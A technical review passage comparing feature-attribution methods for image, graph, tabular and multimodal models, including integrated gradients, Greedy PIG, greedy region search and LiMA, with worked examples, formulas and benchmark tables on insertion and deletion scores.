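Manupriya and colleagues combined maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients, and a smoothed version that averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the image. They tested the combined maps on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), brain scans with and without tumours, photographs of birds, and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced collection of everyday photographs). They measured the area under the perturbation curve, a form of deletion score, so lower is better.

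| Method | Clothing | Brain scans | Birds | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-NN | 3.46 | 11.11 | 4.82 | 5.42 |
| Average of the three maps | 3.51 | 17.24 | 4.84 | 5.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.62 | 16.78 | 4.90 | 5.49 |
| Plain gradients | 3.68 | 17.31 | 5.20 | 5.51 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 3.57 | 17.51 | 5.21 | 5.79 |

SEA-NN has the best score in every column, but on three of the four datasets it beats a simple average of the maps by less than 2 per cent. An ablation on the brain scans gives some idea of how much such scores vary, since with the same λ_1 and λ_2 as in the table, the score is 11.47 instead of 11.11, a difference of 3 per cent.

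The gain on the brain scans is large, about a third, and all nine settings in the ablation keep most of it. Some of this gain may come from the test, because Manupriya and colleagues perturbed the top-scoring pixels in the brain scans but square regions in the other three datasets. SEA-NN scores large images on a 28-by-28 grid and enlarges the result, so its top pixels form solid blocks. The other maps are grainier, and a network can often recover from scattered missing pixels.

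A deletion score is also an odd way to test the removal of redundancy. In the example with the reflection, the order beak, wing, reflection has a better insertion score than beak, reflection, wing (0.64 compared with 0.58), but a worse deletion score (0.40 compared with 0.30), because the response stays high until both copies are gone. If SEA-NN did move duplicates down the list, its deletion score would be worse for it.

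On 98 ImageNet photographs, SEA-NN's top pixels also overlapped more with regions people had marked than those of any other method in the table. When slight noise was added to the bird photographs, its top 5,000 pixels had an average overlap (intersection divided by union) of 0.29 with those chosen for the original photographs, compared with 0.27 for the simple average and 0.18 for smoothed integrated gradients. SEA-NN takes about 15 seconds to produce an explanation, roughly as long as LIME takes on the larger networks, while integrated gradients takes a fraction of a second.

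### Integrated gradients as a one-shot selection

Greedy PIG, the method of Axiotis and colleagues, works with the classifier itself. It builds on integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For a network F, an input x and a blank baseline x′, the score of feature i is

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline x′ to x. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

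Each path from the baseline to the input gives a different attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that only the straight path always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role in the network and have the same values. The method therefore scores exact copies of a feature equally by design.

The overview in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that later variants of integrated gradients mostly change the path or the baseline. For example, *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan et al., 2021) adapts the path to each image to reduce noise in the map. These variants still produce one map from one run.

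Axiotis and colleagues treat the problem as subset selection. Give each feature a mask value s_i between 0 and 1, multiply the input by the mask, and let g(s) be the response. At masks of zeros and ones, g(s) is the ordinary response G(S), so g extends G to partly visible features. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero then gives feature i the score

a_i = the average of ∂g/∂s_i over the masks (α, α, …, α) for α from 0 to 1.

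Choosing the k largest scores is a one-shot answer to the problem of maximising G(S). It is exact if g is linear, because G is then modular. For the three regions, a simple extension that matches the table is

g(s) = 0.5·s_b + 0.5·s_r − 0.48·s_b·s_r + 0.2·s_w.

The scores are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.20, the same as the Shapley values, and the top two are again the copies.

### The adaptive rule

Greedy PIG repeats the calculation after each choice:

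1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Set the mask to 1 for the features in S and to 0 for all others. Raise the other values together from 0 to 1, and average the gradient for each of them along the way.
3. Add the features with the largest averages to S.
4. Return to step 2 until S is large enough.

In the example, the first round selects the beak, assuming the tie breaks that way. With s_b fixed at 1, the gradient for the reflection is 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02 and the gradient for the wing is still 0.20, so the second round selects the wing.

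Greedy search on G would choose the same pair, but it is impractical for individual pixels. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 input values, and ordering them all greedily would take about 11 billion evaluations. Axiotis and colleagues used 100 rounds of 20 gradient steps, for a total of 2,000 gradient computations, the same number they used for ordinary integrated gradients.

Partial masks also let the method detect some combinations that greedy search misses. In the earlier example, the eye and the beak give 0.6 together and nothing alone, while the background always adds 0.1. If g is 0.6·s_eye·s_beak + 0.1·s_background, the first-round scores are 0.3 for the eye, 0.3 for the beak and 0.1 for the background, because the eye is partly visible when the method measures the beak's gradient, and vice versa. Greedy PIG then finds the right pair. But this depends on how the network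 responds to partly masked features, which G doesn't determine. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which both start at a baseline of 0 and have actual values of 1 and 3. Neither input alone raises the output, and both together raise it to 1, yet integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first.

### The softmax information curve

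Axiotis and colleagues evaluate their image explanations with a version of the softmax information curve, which is related to the insertion score. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) proposed the curve in *XRAI*. To compute it, they start from a blurred photograph and sharpen the most important areas first. The vertical axis shows the class probability as a proportion of its value for the original photograph. The horizontal axis shows the information in the partly sharpened image, estimated from its compressed file size.

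They had considered using the number of restored pixels as the horizontal axis but rejected it. A grainy map can spread a given number of pixels over a large part of the image, so counting pixels puts maps with connected regions at a heavy disadvantage. Pixels on edges can also convey more information than pixels in smooth areas.

Axiotis and colleagues count the features kept and use a grey background instead of a blur. They plot the median probability over 1,466 ImageNet photographs for MobileNetV2, a small image classifier. They also plot the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output for all classes is from the output for the full image.

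| Method | Area under the probability curve (higher is better) | Area under the divergence curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy PIG | 0.849 | 0.666 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.443 | 1.137 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.264 | 2.081 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.262 | 2.064 |
| Integrated gradients with blurring | 0.190 | 2.081 |

Recomputing the scores after each selection more than triples the area under the first curve, while adapting the path, as guided integrated gradients does, makes almost no difference here.

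Greedy PIG has an advantage in this test because it optimises the same response that the curve measures, with the same grey background. Each feature is also a single colour value, so the method can combine thousands of scattered values into a pattern that raises the class probability without resembling the object. Axiotis and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is unsure about the full image, the selected features can give a much more confident output than the full image does. A high curve is good evidence that the search works, but weaker evidence that it finds the features the classifier relied on.

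A different test gives some independent support. Axiotis and colleagues arranged confidently classified photographs in 25 two-by-two grids and explained each of the four classes in turn. An explanation counted as correct if most of its top 15,000 features lay in the quarter showing that class. Greedy PIG was correct in 83 per cent of cases and integrated gradients in 66 per cent.

### Graphs and tables

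The same procedure works for other inputs, such as graphs, where the features are the edges. The model is a three-layer graph network that labels nodes, such as papers in a citation network, and the aim is to keep the labels accurate with fewer edges. On three datasets, Greedy PIG preserved accuracy better than integrated gradients or random selection, and removing more than half of the edges had a negligible effect.

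For the experiment on tabular data, Axiotis and colleagues used each method to rank features across the whole of Criteo, a dataset for predicting clicks on advertisements. They then trained new models on the top k features alone. With five features, the validation loss was 0.472 for Greedy PIG and 0.483 for integrated gradients. With 30, it was 0.451 and 0.453. Greedy PIG's larger advantage on short lists is consistent with integrated gradients ranking some duplicates near the top. Because the models are new, however, the test measures how useful the features are for prediction and provides little evidence about the original model.

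One variant used a single gradient per round instead of an average over five points. It did almost as well, with a loss of 0.473 for five features, so most of the benefit on this task seems to come from recomputing the scores.

### Proofs and motivation

Axiotis and colleagues prove that once Greedy PIG has selected one of several identical features, the remaining copies score zero. Recomputing the attributions therefore removes one fault of integrated gradients, but this result doesn't bound how far the final subset is from the best one.

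The 1 − 1/e theorem motivates Greedy PIG but doesn't guarantee its performance. Nobody has shown that these networks' responses are monotone and submodular, or even weakly submodular. Greedy PIG also ranks features by average gradients, which can differ from the marginal gains used in the proof, and it may add many features per round without checking whether they duplicate each other.

Research on parallel algorithms provides another motivation. An adaptive round is a batch of evaluations that don't depend on each other's results. According to *An Optimal Approximation for Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint* (2018), no algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum for every monotone submodular function in substantially fewer than log n rounds, while some algorithms come arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e of the optimum in a number of rounds proportional to log n. A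 one-shot map uses only one round, which is a good reason to expect that it will sometimes select badly. But the bound is for algorithms that evaluate G on subsets, whereas integrated gradients uses gradients at partial masks. The bound also doesn't imply that any particular method with more rounds succeeds.

### Learning a function or recomputing the scores

SEA-NN has the stronger theoretical guarantee, which applies to greedy search on its learned function. Once it has its attribution maps, it can also rank all the pixels without running the classifier again. But if none of the maps shows that two regions are interchangeable, the learned function can't account for this. Greedy PIG is more closely connected to the classifier, because it measures redundancy directly by making one region visible and checking how the gradients of the others change. Recomputing the gradients is the more convincing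 way to remove redundancy, although the published tests don't compare the two methods.

A greedy procedure run on a fixed attribution map can still select redundant regions. XRAI, the region method that Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced along with their curve, adds one segment at a time and ignores pixels that earlier segments already cover. This removes overlap in area, but a separate region with the same evidence keeps its full score. Methods for other tasks still use fixed scores. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) computes integrated gradients once and then removes the highest-scoring components one by one until an attention weight falls below a threshold.

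Whether an explanation should remove redundancy depends on its purpose. *MinShap* (2026) separates how much a feature contributes from whether it is redundant given the rest, and a feature can be both important and redundant. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) similarly distinguishes maps that show all the evidence from maps that show a minimal set. Its tests remove the least important inputs first, so maps that keep the redundant evidence score higher.

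Removing duplicates also forces an arbitrary choice of which copy to keep. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues that a reliable explainer should not favour one of two redundant features without a reason. Greedy PIG favours one without a reason when it breaks a tie between copies. *MCIR* (2026) scores features by the information they add to a chosen set of related features. It gives no extra credit to exact duplicates, but the chosen sets determine which copy keeps its credit.

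In the example, "beak and wing" is the better short explanation, since those two regions nearly reproduce the full response. However, hiding the beak would lower the response only from 0.72 to 0.70, because the reflection is still there, so the explanation does not show that the classifier needs the beak.

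## 2024: greedy search over image regions

*Less Is More* (2024) is by Chen and colleagues, a different group from the Chen and colleagues who developed L2X. Their method uses an attribution map from an existing method to group small patches into regions, then adds regions one at a time according to a sum of four scores. Two of these form a two-sided score, which tests both whether the selected regions are enough and whether the classifier needs them. Chen and colleagues measured insertion and deletion scores on several thousand photographs, whereas STREAK's image explanations had no numerical evaluation.

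### Grouping patches with a prior map

The borrowed attribution map is called the prior map. The division into regions has three steps:

1. Cut the image into an N × N grid of patches.
2. Shrink the prior map to the same grid, so that each patch has one importance value.
3. Rank the patches by importance. The first d patches form the first region, the next d the second, and so on, which gives m = N²/d regions.

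For photographs of birds, Chen and colleagues use a 10 × 10 grid and four patches per region. This gives 25 regions, each covering 4 per cent of the image. For faces they use a 28 × 28 grid and eight patches per region, which gives 98 regions of about 1 per cent each. The mask is black.

A region is therefore a set of patches with neighbouring ranks, and these patches can lie anywhere in the photograph. The search can reorder the regions but can't split them.

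This can help with pairs like the eye and the beak, which ordinary greedy search misses because neither has any effect alone. If the prior map ranks both near the top, they may end up in the same region, and the search can then find the pair in its first step. But grouping can also preserve redundancy. If the map gives the beak and its reflection equal scores, they are likely to end up in one region, and the search then has to keep both or neither.

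Most of the paper's detailed experiments use HSIC-Attribution as the prior map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) introduced this method, which runs the classifier on images where each patch is masked with probability 1/2. It then uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion to measure how strongly the output depends on whether each patch is visible. The criterion compares pairs of masked images. It is high if two images tend to have similar outputs when the patch is visible in both or masked in both, and close to zero if the patch makes no difference.

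Novello and colleagues use 764 or 1,536 masked images per explanation, and with the smaller number their method is about eight times faster than RISE. However, their criterion measures how strongly the response depends on a patch, not whether the patch raises or lowers it. A patch that shows another animal can therefore score high because it lowers the response. A greedy search that starts from this map may move such patches down the order.

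### Four scores

Let φ(S) be the feature vector just before the network's final layer when only the regions in S are visible. For birds, the target vector t contains the final layer's weights for the class, and for faces it is the feature vector of the full photograph. The method needs no gradients, but it needs these vectors, which a service that returns only class probabilities would not supply.

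The confidence score deals with the fact that a mostly black photograph is unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary classifiers can be very sure of themselves on such inputs. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, give the example of a handwritten 1 that they gradually rotate. A standard network calls it a 2 and later a 5, with high probability each time. They instead train a network to output a non-negative amount of evidence for each of K classes. If E is the total evidence, the uncertainty is K/(E + K), and Chen and colleagues define

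confidence(S) = 1 − K/(E + K).

With ten classes and no evidence, confidence is 0. With 40 units of evidence for one class, it is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. It is also 0.8 if the 40 units are split evenly between two classes, so the score doesn't depend on which class the regions support.

This score also comes from a second network, which Chen and colleagues train separately from the one they want to explain. They use a logarithmic loss that Sensoy and colleagues had tested and rejected because it produced excessively strong beliefs and less stable results.

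The effectiveness score rewards variety. For each selected region, it takes the distance to the most similar other selected region and adds up these distances:

effectiveness(S) = the sum over i in S of the smallest dist(φ({i}), φ({j})) over the other regions j in S.

Here dist is the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones. Like confidence, this score does not use the target.

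The other two scores do refer to it:

consistency(S) = cos(φ(S), t),

collaboration(S) = 1 − cos(φ(V \ S), t),

where V is the set of all regions and cos is the cosine similarity. Consistency is high if the selected regions alone resemble the target. Collaboration is high if the remaining regions no longer do. Together they form a two-sided score. Chen and colleagues motivate collaboration with regions that have little effect in isolation but are indispensable as part of a group.

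The photograph with the reflected beak shows how these scores can pull in different directions. Take the response G as a stand-in for the similarity to the target. Suppose that the cosine distance is 0.1 between the beak and its reflection and 0.8 between either of them and the wing. Leaving out confidence, the two candidate pairs score as follows:

| Pair | Consistency | Collaboration | Effectiveness | Sum |
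|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak, reflection | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Beak, wing | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 2.80 |

The two-sided score alone is higher for the duplicates, 1.32 to 1.20, because the response collapses only when both copies are gone. Adding the effectiveness score reverses the ranking.

The overall score is the sum of the four scores, weighted equally by default. Effectiveness is a sum over the selected regions, so it can keep growing as the subset does, while the other three scores stay within fixed ranges. With 98 regions, effectiveness can account for most of the total despite the equal weights.

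### The search and its cost

The search applies the ordinary greedy algorithm to the summed score. Chen and colleagues run it until it has ordered all m regions to calculate insertion and deletion scores.

Selecting k of m regions takes km − k(k − 1)/2 candidate evaluations. Each evaluation needs three forward passes, two through the explained network (one on the selected regions and one on the remaining regions) and one through the evidential network on the selected regions. The effectiveness score adds almost no computation because the first step already computes the feature vector of each region.

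| | Regions selected | Candidate evaluations | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, 25 regions | 25 | 325 | 975 |
| Face, 98 regions | 10 | 935 | 2,805 |
| Face, 98 regions | 98 | 4,851 | 14,553 |

Computing the prior map takes additional passes. HSIC-Attribution uses 1,536, more than the search itself uses for a bird image. Grouping patches still saves many evaluations on face images, since ordering all 784 patches separately would take 307,720 candidate evaluations.

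In a timing test with 98 regions, running time grew almost linearly with the number of regions selected. Chen and colleagues name computation time as the main limitation of their method, because smaller regions can give more accurate explanations but take longer to search.

### The claimed guarantee

Chen and colleagues state that the summed score is monotone and submodular, provided that each added region contributes to the interpretation. Their proof also assumes that each region is small enough to change the network's output only slightly, so they treat its gain in confidence, consistency and collaboration as nearly the same whichever regions are already selected. The diminishing returns then come from the effectiveness score, because a new region is likely to have a closer neighbour in a larger subset. From these two properties, they conclude that greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e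 of the best possible sum for a subset of the same size.

Chen and colleagues no longer assume either property in a 2025 follow-up, and Gu and colleagues have since proved that the two-sided score is not submodular except in degenerate cases. Even a valid guarantee would apply to the sum of the four scores, which includes a second network's confidence, and not to the class probability that insertion and deletion scores measure.

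### Results on correctly classified images

The experiments use two collections of celebrity faces, Celeb-A and VGG-Face2, and CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Chen and colleagues chose 2,000 people at random from each face collection, with one photograph per person, and three correctly classified photographs of each bird species, 600 in all. They explained the decisions of ResNet-101 networks, a standard convolutional design, trained to recognise faces or birds. They also explained decisions in which the network misclassified a bird.

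Six attribution methods served as both prior maps and baselines. They include Grad-CAM, a white-box method that weights the activations of a convolutional layer by their gradients, and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that uses random masks. Each cell gives the score of the map alone, then the score after the search.

| Prior map | Celeb-A deletion | Celeb-A insertion | VGG-Face2 deletion | VGG-Face2 insertion | Birds deletion | Birds insertion |
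|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.1453 → 0.1254 | 0.4632 → 0.5465 | 0.1907 → 0.1589 | 0.5612 → 0.6287 | 0.0682 → 0.0675 | 0.6585 → 0.6927 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.2865 → 0.1549 | 0.3721 → 0.4927 | 0.3103 → 0.1982 | 0.4733 → 0.5867 | 0.0810 → 0.0726 | 0.7224 → 0.7231 |
| LIME | 0.1484 → 0.1366 | 0.5246 → 0.5496 | 0.2034 → 0.1653 | 0.6185 → 0.6314 | 0.1070 → 0.0941 | 0.6812 → 0.6994 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.1409 → 0.1352 | 0.5246 → 0.5504 | 0.2119 → 0.1669 | 0.6132 → 0.6314 | 0.1016 → 0.0951 | 0.6763 → 0.6920 |
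| RISE | 0.1444 → 0.1264 | 0.5703 → 0.5719 | 0.1375 → 0.1346 | 0.6530 → 0.6548 | 0.0665 → 0.0630 | 0.7193 → 0.7245 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.1151 → 0.1054 | 0.5692 → 0.5752 | 0.1317 → 0.1304 | 0.6694 → 0.6705 | 0.0647 → 0.0613 | 0.6843 → 0.7262 |

The search improves all 36 scores, which is unlikely to be chance, but the size of the improvement varies a lot. Grad-CAM gains the most on Celeb-A, where its deletion score falls by 46 per cent and its insertion score rises by 32 per cent. Even after the search, it performs much worse than HSIC-Attribution does without any search, so a good prior map matters more here than searching with a bad one.

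The gains are smaller with HSIC-Attribution, the best prior map overall. On Celeb-A, deletion improves by 8.4 per cent and insertion by 1.1 per cent. On VGG-Face2, the changes are only 1.0 and 0.2 per cent, which Chen and colleagues suggest may be due to noisy photographs. The paper gives no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether differences this small are due to chance.

With the HSIC-Attribution map, the largest insertion gain is 6.1 per cent, on the birds, but this map is a weak baseline for insertion. Novello and colleagues had already found that HSIC-Attribution led the black-box methods on deletion while RISE led on insertion. They explain that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion. Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of the existing maps on the birds, 0.7224, and the best result after the search, 0.7262, is only about 0.5 per cent higher.

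Two features of the comparison favour the search. It maximises quantities similar to the test scores, since consistency resembles the response that the insertion score averages, and collaboration resembles the drop that improves the deletion score. It also reveals and masks whole groups of patches, while the baselines rank pixels. The paper doesn't include a control that puts the same regions in the order of the prior map, without any search, which would show how much of the gain comes from the grouping.

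The search can also find regions that give the classifier higher confidence than the whole photograph does. In an example from Chen and colleagues' conference talk, the classifier's confidence was 0.73 for the full image and 0.95 for the selected regions. Adding back all the other regions must therefore lower the response, so G is not monotone for this photograph. It is useful to know that the search removed distracting evidence, but the 0.95 is for an edited image, and the classifier made its original prediction with the distractions present.

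### Which scores matter

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the summed score and repeated the experiment with HSIC-Attribution as the prior map. Each cell lists the deletion result, then the insertion result.

| Scores in the sum | Celeb-A | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.1054; 0.5752 | 0.0613; 0.7262 |
| Without confidence | 0.1074; 0.5735 | 0.0632; 0.7169 |
| Without effectiveness | 0.1993; 0.2616 | 0.0623; 0.7227 |
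| Without consistency | 0.1067; 0.5712 | 0.0651; 0.6753 |
| Without collaboration | 0.1088; 0.5750 | 0.0811; 0.7090 |
| Consistency and collaboration only | 0.1558; 0.3617 | 0.0641; 0.7181 |
| Effectiveness only | 0.1211; 0.5615 | 0.0835; 0.6383 |
| Confidence only | 0.3161; 0.1795 | 0.3850; 0.3455 |

The full sum gives the best result in every column, but the terms that contribute most differ between the two datasets. On the birds, the two-sided score contributes most and effectiveness contributes little. Removing collaboration worsens deletion most and removing consistency worsens insertion most, as expected from their formulas.

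On the faces, removing the effectiveness score lowers the insertion score to 0.2616, less than half that of the prior map alone, while using only the effectiveness score gives 0.5615. This is odd, because the method is meant to explain why a network recognised a particular person, and the effectiveness score ignores who the person is. One possible reason is that the regions are small. The first steps compare images that are about 99 per cent black, and similarity to the target probably means little for such images. If the target-dependent scores are mostly noise at this stage, a rule that spreads the selection over different kinds of region could easily do better. The regions also still carry information from the prior map, whatever their order.

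Chen and colleagues also varied the weights on the bird dataset and concluded that users need not worry much about them. This holds for consistency and collaboration, where raising the weight from 1 to 20 changes the insertion score by about 1 per cent or less. The same increase for confidence lowers the insertion score from 0.7262 to 0.5979 and more than doubles the deletion score. In their follow-up, they set the weights to 20 for consistency, 5 for collaboration, 0.05 for confidence and 0.01 for effectiveness, so the objective is almost entirely the two-sided score.

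### Dependence on the prior map

The most informative ablation removes the prior map and searches over single patches of a regular grid. Each table cell again lists the deletion score, then the insertion score.

| Method | Celeb-A | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Search over 7 × 7 patches | 0.1493; 0.5642 | 0.1061; 0.6903 |
| Search over 10 × 10 patches | 0.1365; 0.5459 | 0.1024; 0.6159 |
| Search over 14 × 14 patches | 0.1284; 0.5562 | 0.0853; 0.5805 |
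| HSIC-Attribution, no search | 0.1151; 0.5692 | 0.0647; 0.6843 |
| HSIC-Attribution and search | 0.1054; 0.5752 | 0.0613; 0.7262 |

Without the prior map, the search over patches has a deletion score between 0.0853 and 0.1061 on the birds, worse than the 0.0647 of HSIC-Attribution alone. On Celeb-A, it does worse than HSIC-Attribution on both deletion and insertion for all three grids. It does better only on insertion for the birds with the coarsest grid, by less than 1 per cent.

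Finer grids improve deletion but, on the birds, make insertion much worse. Each patch in the 7 × 7 grid consists of four patches from the 14 × 14 grid, so the finer search could have revealed the same areas in nearly the same order and come close to the coarse grid's insertion score of 0.6903. It scored 0.5805, even though it evaluated about 19,300 candidates, compared with 1,225 for the coarse grid. Either the greedy steps or the summed score must have led the finer search to a worse order. Both are plausible, since a single small patch gives the network little to respond to and the effectiveness score has more weight when there are more regions.

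Besides saving time, the prior map groups patches that are likely to matter into the same region, so the first greedy steps compare combinations of patches rather than individual ones.

The result also depends on the grid and region size. Chen and colleagues tried seven combinations on the birds, including two that group single pixels, all with HSIC-Attribution as the prior map. Only the setting used for the main results, a 10 × 10 grid with four patches per region, beats HSIC-Attribution alone on deletion. Three of the seven beat it on insertion. On Celeb-A, two of nine combinations beat it on both scores. Because these tests use the same validation sets as the main comparison, the reported gains over HSIC-Attribution are probably somewhat larger than a user would get on new images with settings chosen in advance.

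In their follow-up, Chen and colleagues divided images into superpixels or regions produced by a segmentation model, so they no longer needed a prior map.

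## 2025–2026: faster search, and explanations of detectors and caption models

Chen and colleagues released LiMA, the follow-up to *Less Is More*, in April 2025 and later revised it. LiMA does not use the prior map. They also extended region search to object detectors and to language models that describe images. These extensions keep the greedy search and replace the response G(S) with one that suits the task.

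All of these methods are slow. Ordering 50 regions greedily takes 1,275 candidate evaluations, and a two-sided score needs two model calls for each, or about 2,550 in total. LiMA's search cuts the number of calls by about a third. PhaseWin, which Gu and colleagues released in June 2026, cuts it by between half and four fifths on most models.

### Regions without a prior map

By default, LiMA divides an image into 49 superpixels with SLICO, an algorithm that clusters neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It can also use Segment Anything, a segmentation model whose masks follow objects and their parts. These masks can overlap or leave gaps, so LiMA removes each overlap from the larger mask and groups all uncovered pixels into one extra region. For sound, it divides the spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies over time, into a regular grid.

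Superpixels work better on average than Segment Anything masks for CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, superpixels scored 0.744 for insertion and 0.093 for deletion, compared with 0.715 and 0.191 for Segment Anything. The search can only keep or hide a whole region, so it can't separate useful from distracting evidence inside one large mask.

The ranking reverses on some photographs. In three examples where Segment Anything produced oversized masks, the explanations covered an average of 66.5 per cent of the image with Segment Anything and 21.6 per cent with SLICO. In three others, SLICO split the important object into many pieces, and the explanations covered 18.1 per cent with Segment Anything and 61.3 per cent with SLICO. Chen and colleagues chose these six photographs to illustrate the two problems, so they don't show how common either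 problem is.

### A reweighted score

LiMA keeps the four scores of the 2024 method but no longer needs a second network for confidence. It uses the entropy H of the model's own output over C classes:

confidence(S) = 1 − H/log C.

This is 0 if all classes are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain. The full score is

20 · consistency + 5 · collaboration + 0.05 · confidence + 0.01 · effectiveness.

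For models such as CLIP, the target vector that defines consistency and collaboration is the text encoding of the class name.

The higher weight on consistency can change which regions the search selects. In the earlier photograph with a reflected beak, the beak and its reflection scored higher than the beak and the wing, by 1.32 to 1.20, when consistency and collaboration had equal weights. With a weight of 20 on consistency and 5 on collaboration, the beak and the wing score higher, by 16.5 to 14.4, even without the effectiveness score.

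Collaboration also helps with regions that matter only together. Suppose again that an eye and a beak give 0.6 together and nothing alone, while the background always adds 0.1. Greedy search on G starts with the background. Under LiMA's weights, the eye scores 20 × 0 + 5 × (1 − 0.1) = 4.5, because hiding it leaves only the background's 0.1. The background scores 20 × 0.1 + 5 × (1 − 0.6) = 4. The search therefore starts with the eye or the beak and adds the other next.

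Chen and colleagues varied the weights on 100 inputs. Without the collaboration term, CLIP's insertion score fell from 0.798 to 0.718 and its deletion score more than doubled, from 0.120 to 0.253. Dropping the confidence or effectiveness term changed the insertion scores on images by less than 0.01. On audio, the insertion score rose from 0.396 to 0.428 without the confidence term. LiMA could probably omit these two terms on most images.

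### Filling the order from both ends

Ordinary greedy search builds the order from the front. LiMA's bidirectional search also fills it from the back:

1. Score every unplaced region together with the regions already at the front, and add the best one to the front.
2. Take the eight unplaced regions with the lowest scores from step 1.
3. Score each of the eight together with the regions already at the back. Put the one with the lowest score at the back, ahead of those placed there earlier.
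4. Repeat until every region has a place. Once eight or fewer regions remain after step 1, fill the front only.

Each full round places two regions, so the number of candidates falls twice as fast. For 49 regions, the front steps take 645 evaluations and the back steps take 160, a total of 805 compared with 1,225 for ordinary greedy search. With two model calls per evaluation and 50 additional calls, the search takes 1,660 calls instead of 2,500. The number of model calls still grows quadratically with the number of regions.

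The saving has a drawback. Chen and colleagues compared the two searches on ImageBind, a model that represents images, sound and text in one space.

| Search | Regions considered for the back | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy | – | 0.8099 | 0.1260 | 32 |
| Bidirectional | 1 | 0.6445 | 0.2048 | 16 |
| Bidirectional | 8 | 0.7463 | 0.1280 | 20 |
| Bidirectional | 16 | 0.7542 | 0.1269 | 25 |

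With the default of eight regions, the insertion score falls by about 8 per cent while the deletion score barely changes. Considering 16 regions recovers only a small part of the loss. A likely reason is that the search places regions at the back before it has finished choosing the front, and it can't move them later. A region that would become useful beside a later choice may already be near the end.

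### Results across models, images and sound

Chen and colleagues tested LiMA on convolutional networks, transformers, models with the newer Mamba architecture, and audio models. Each cell in the table gives the deletion score, then the insertion score. The comparison method is the one from outside the group with the highest insertion score.

| Model and data | Comparison method | 2024 method | LiMA |
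|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L, ImageNet | RISE: 0.1615; 0.5345 | 0.1351; 0.6752 | 0.0926; 0.7441 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | RISE: 0.1101; 0.4920 | 0.0643; 0.5063 | 0.0567; 0.6538 |
| Vision Mamba, ImageNet | RISE: 0.2008; 0.5352 | 0.1387; 0.6281 | 0.0825; 0.6957 |
| ResNet-101, Celeb-A faces | RISE: 0.1444; 0.5703 | 0.1054; 0.5752 | 0.0668; 0.5849 |
| ResNet-101, birds | Grad-CAM: 0.0810; 0.7224 | 0.0613; 0.7262 | 0.0560; 0.7748 |
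| ImageBind, sounds | VarGrad: 0.0755; 0.2121 | not tested | 0.0329; 0.3899 |

LiMA improves on the 2024 method in every row where both have results, although the insertion gain on faces is under 2 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because aligned face photographs contain fewer complex interactions. LiMA changes the regions, the weights and the search together, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible. Some gradient methods have better deletion scores than LiMA. Integrated gradients reaches 0.0521 on ResNet-101 and 0.0313 on the sounds, but its insertion scores are poor, at 0.148 and 0.129.

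RISE used only 500 masked images in these tests, compared with LiMA's 1,660 calls on photographs, and each method ranked its own units. Gu and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on CLIP ViT-L/14. They converted every attribution map into an order over the same superpixels and gave the baselines larger budgets. HSIC-Attribution reached an insertion score of 0.676 with 1,536 calls, and RISE reached 0.636 with 5,000. Ordinary greedy search scored 0.824 with about 1,736 calls. The 2024 paper lacked this control. The results suggest that most of the advantage comes from the search rather than the choice of regions, although, as in the 2024 comparison, the search optimises nearly what the test measures.

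LiMA takes about 9 seconds per image on CLIP ViT-L and 199 seconds on LanguageBind, a larger multimodal model, compared with 2 and 67 seconds for RISE. Dividing the image into more regions adds time for little gain. On ImageBind, going from 49 to 100 regions raises the time from 20 to 158 seconds and the insertion score from 0.746 to 0.749.

### Detectors: box overlap times confidence

An object detector returns many boxes, each with a confidence for every class. Explaining one detection requires a response that captures both where the object is and what it is. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, define it as

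G(S) = the largest value of overlap × confidence over all boxes that the detector returns when only S is visible.

The overlap is the area the box shares with the target box, divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose only the bird's beak is visible and the detector returns two boxes. One has an overlap of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.6 for "bird", and the other has 0.8 and 0.3. The products are 0.30 and 0.24, so the response is 0.30. The method includes boxes with very low confidence, which a detector would normally discard. Without them, the response would be zero for most small subsets, and the search would have nothing to guide its first steps.

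Visual Precision Search divides the image into 100 superpixels and runs ordinary greedy search on the two-sided score G(S) + 1 − G(V \ S). This takes 10,100 model calls. The main tests use the method to explain correct detections by Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions. They cover ordinary objects in the COCO photo collection, objects that a phrase refers to (RefCOCO), and rare classes (LVIS). The strongest competitor on insertion is D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors.

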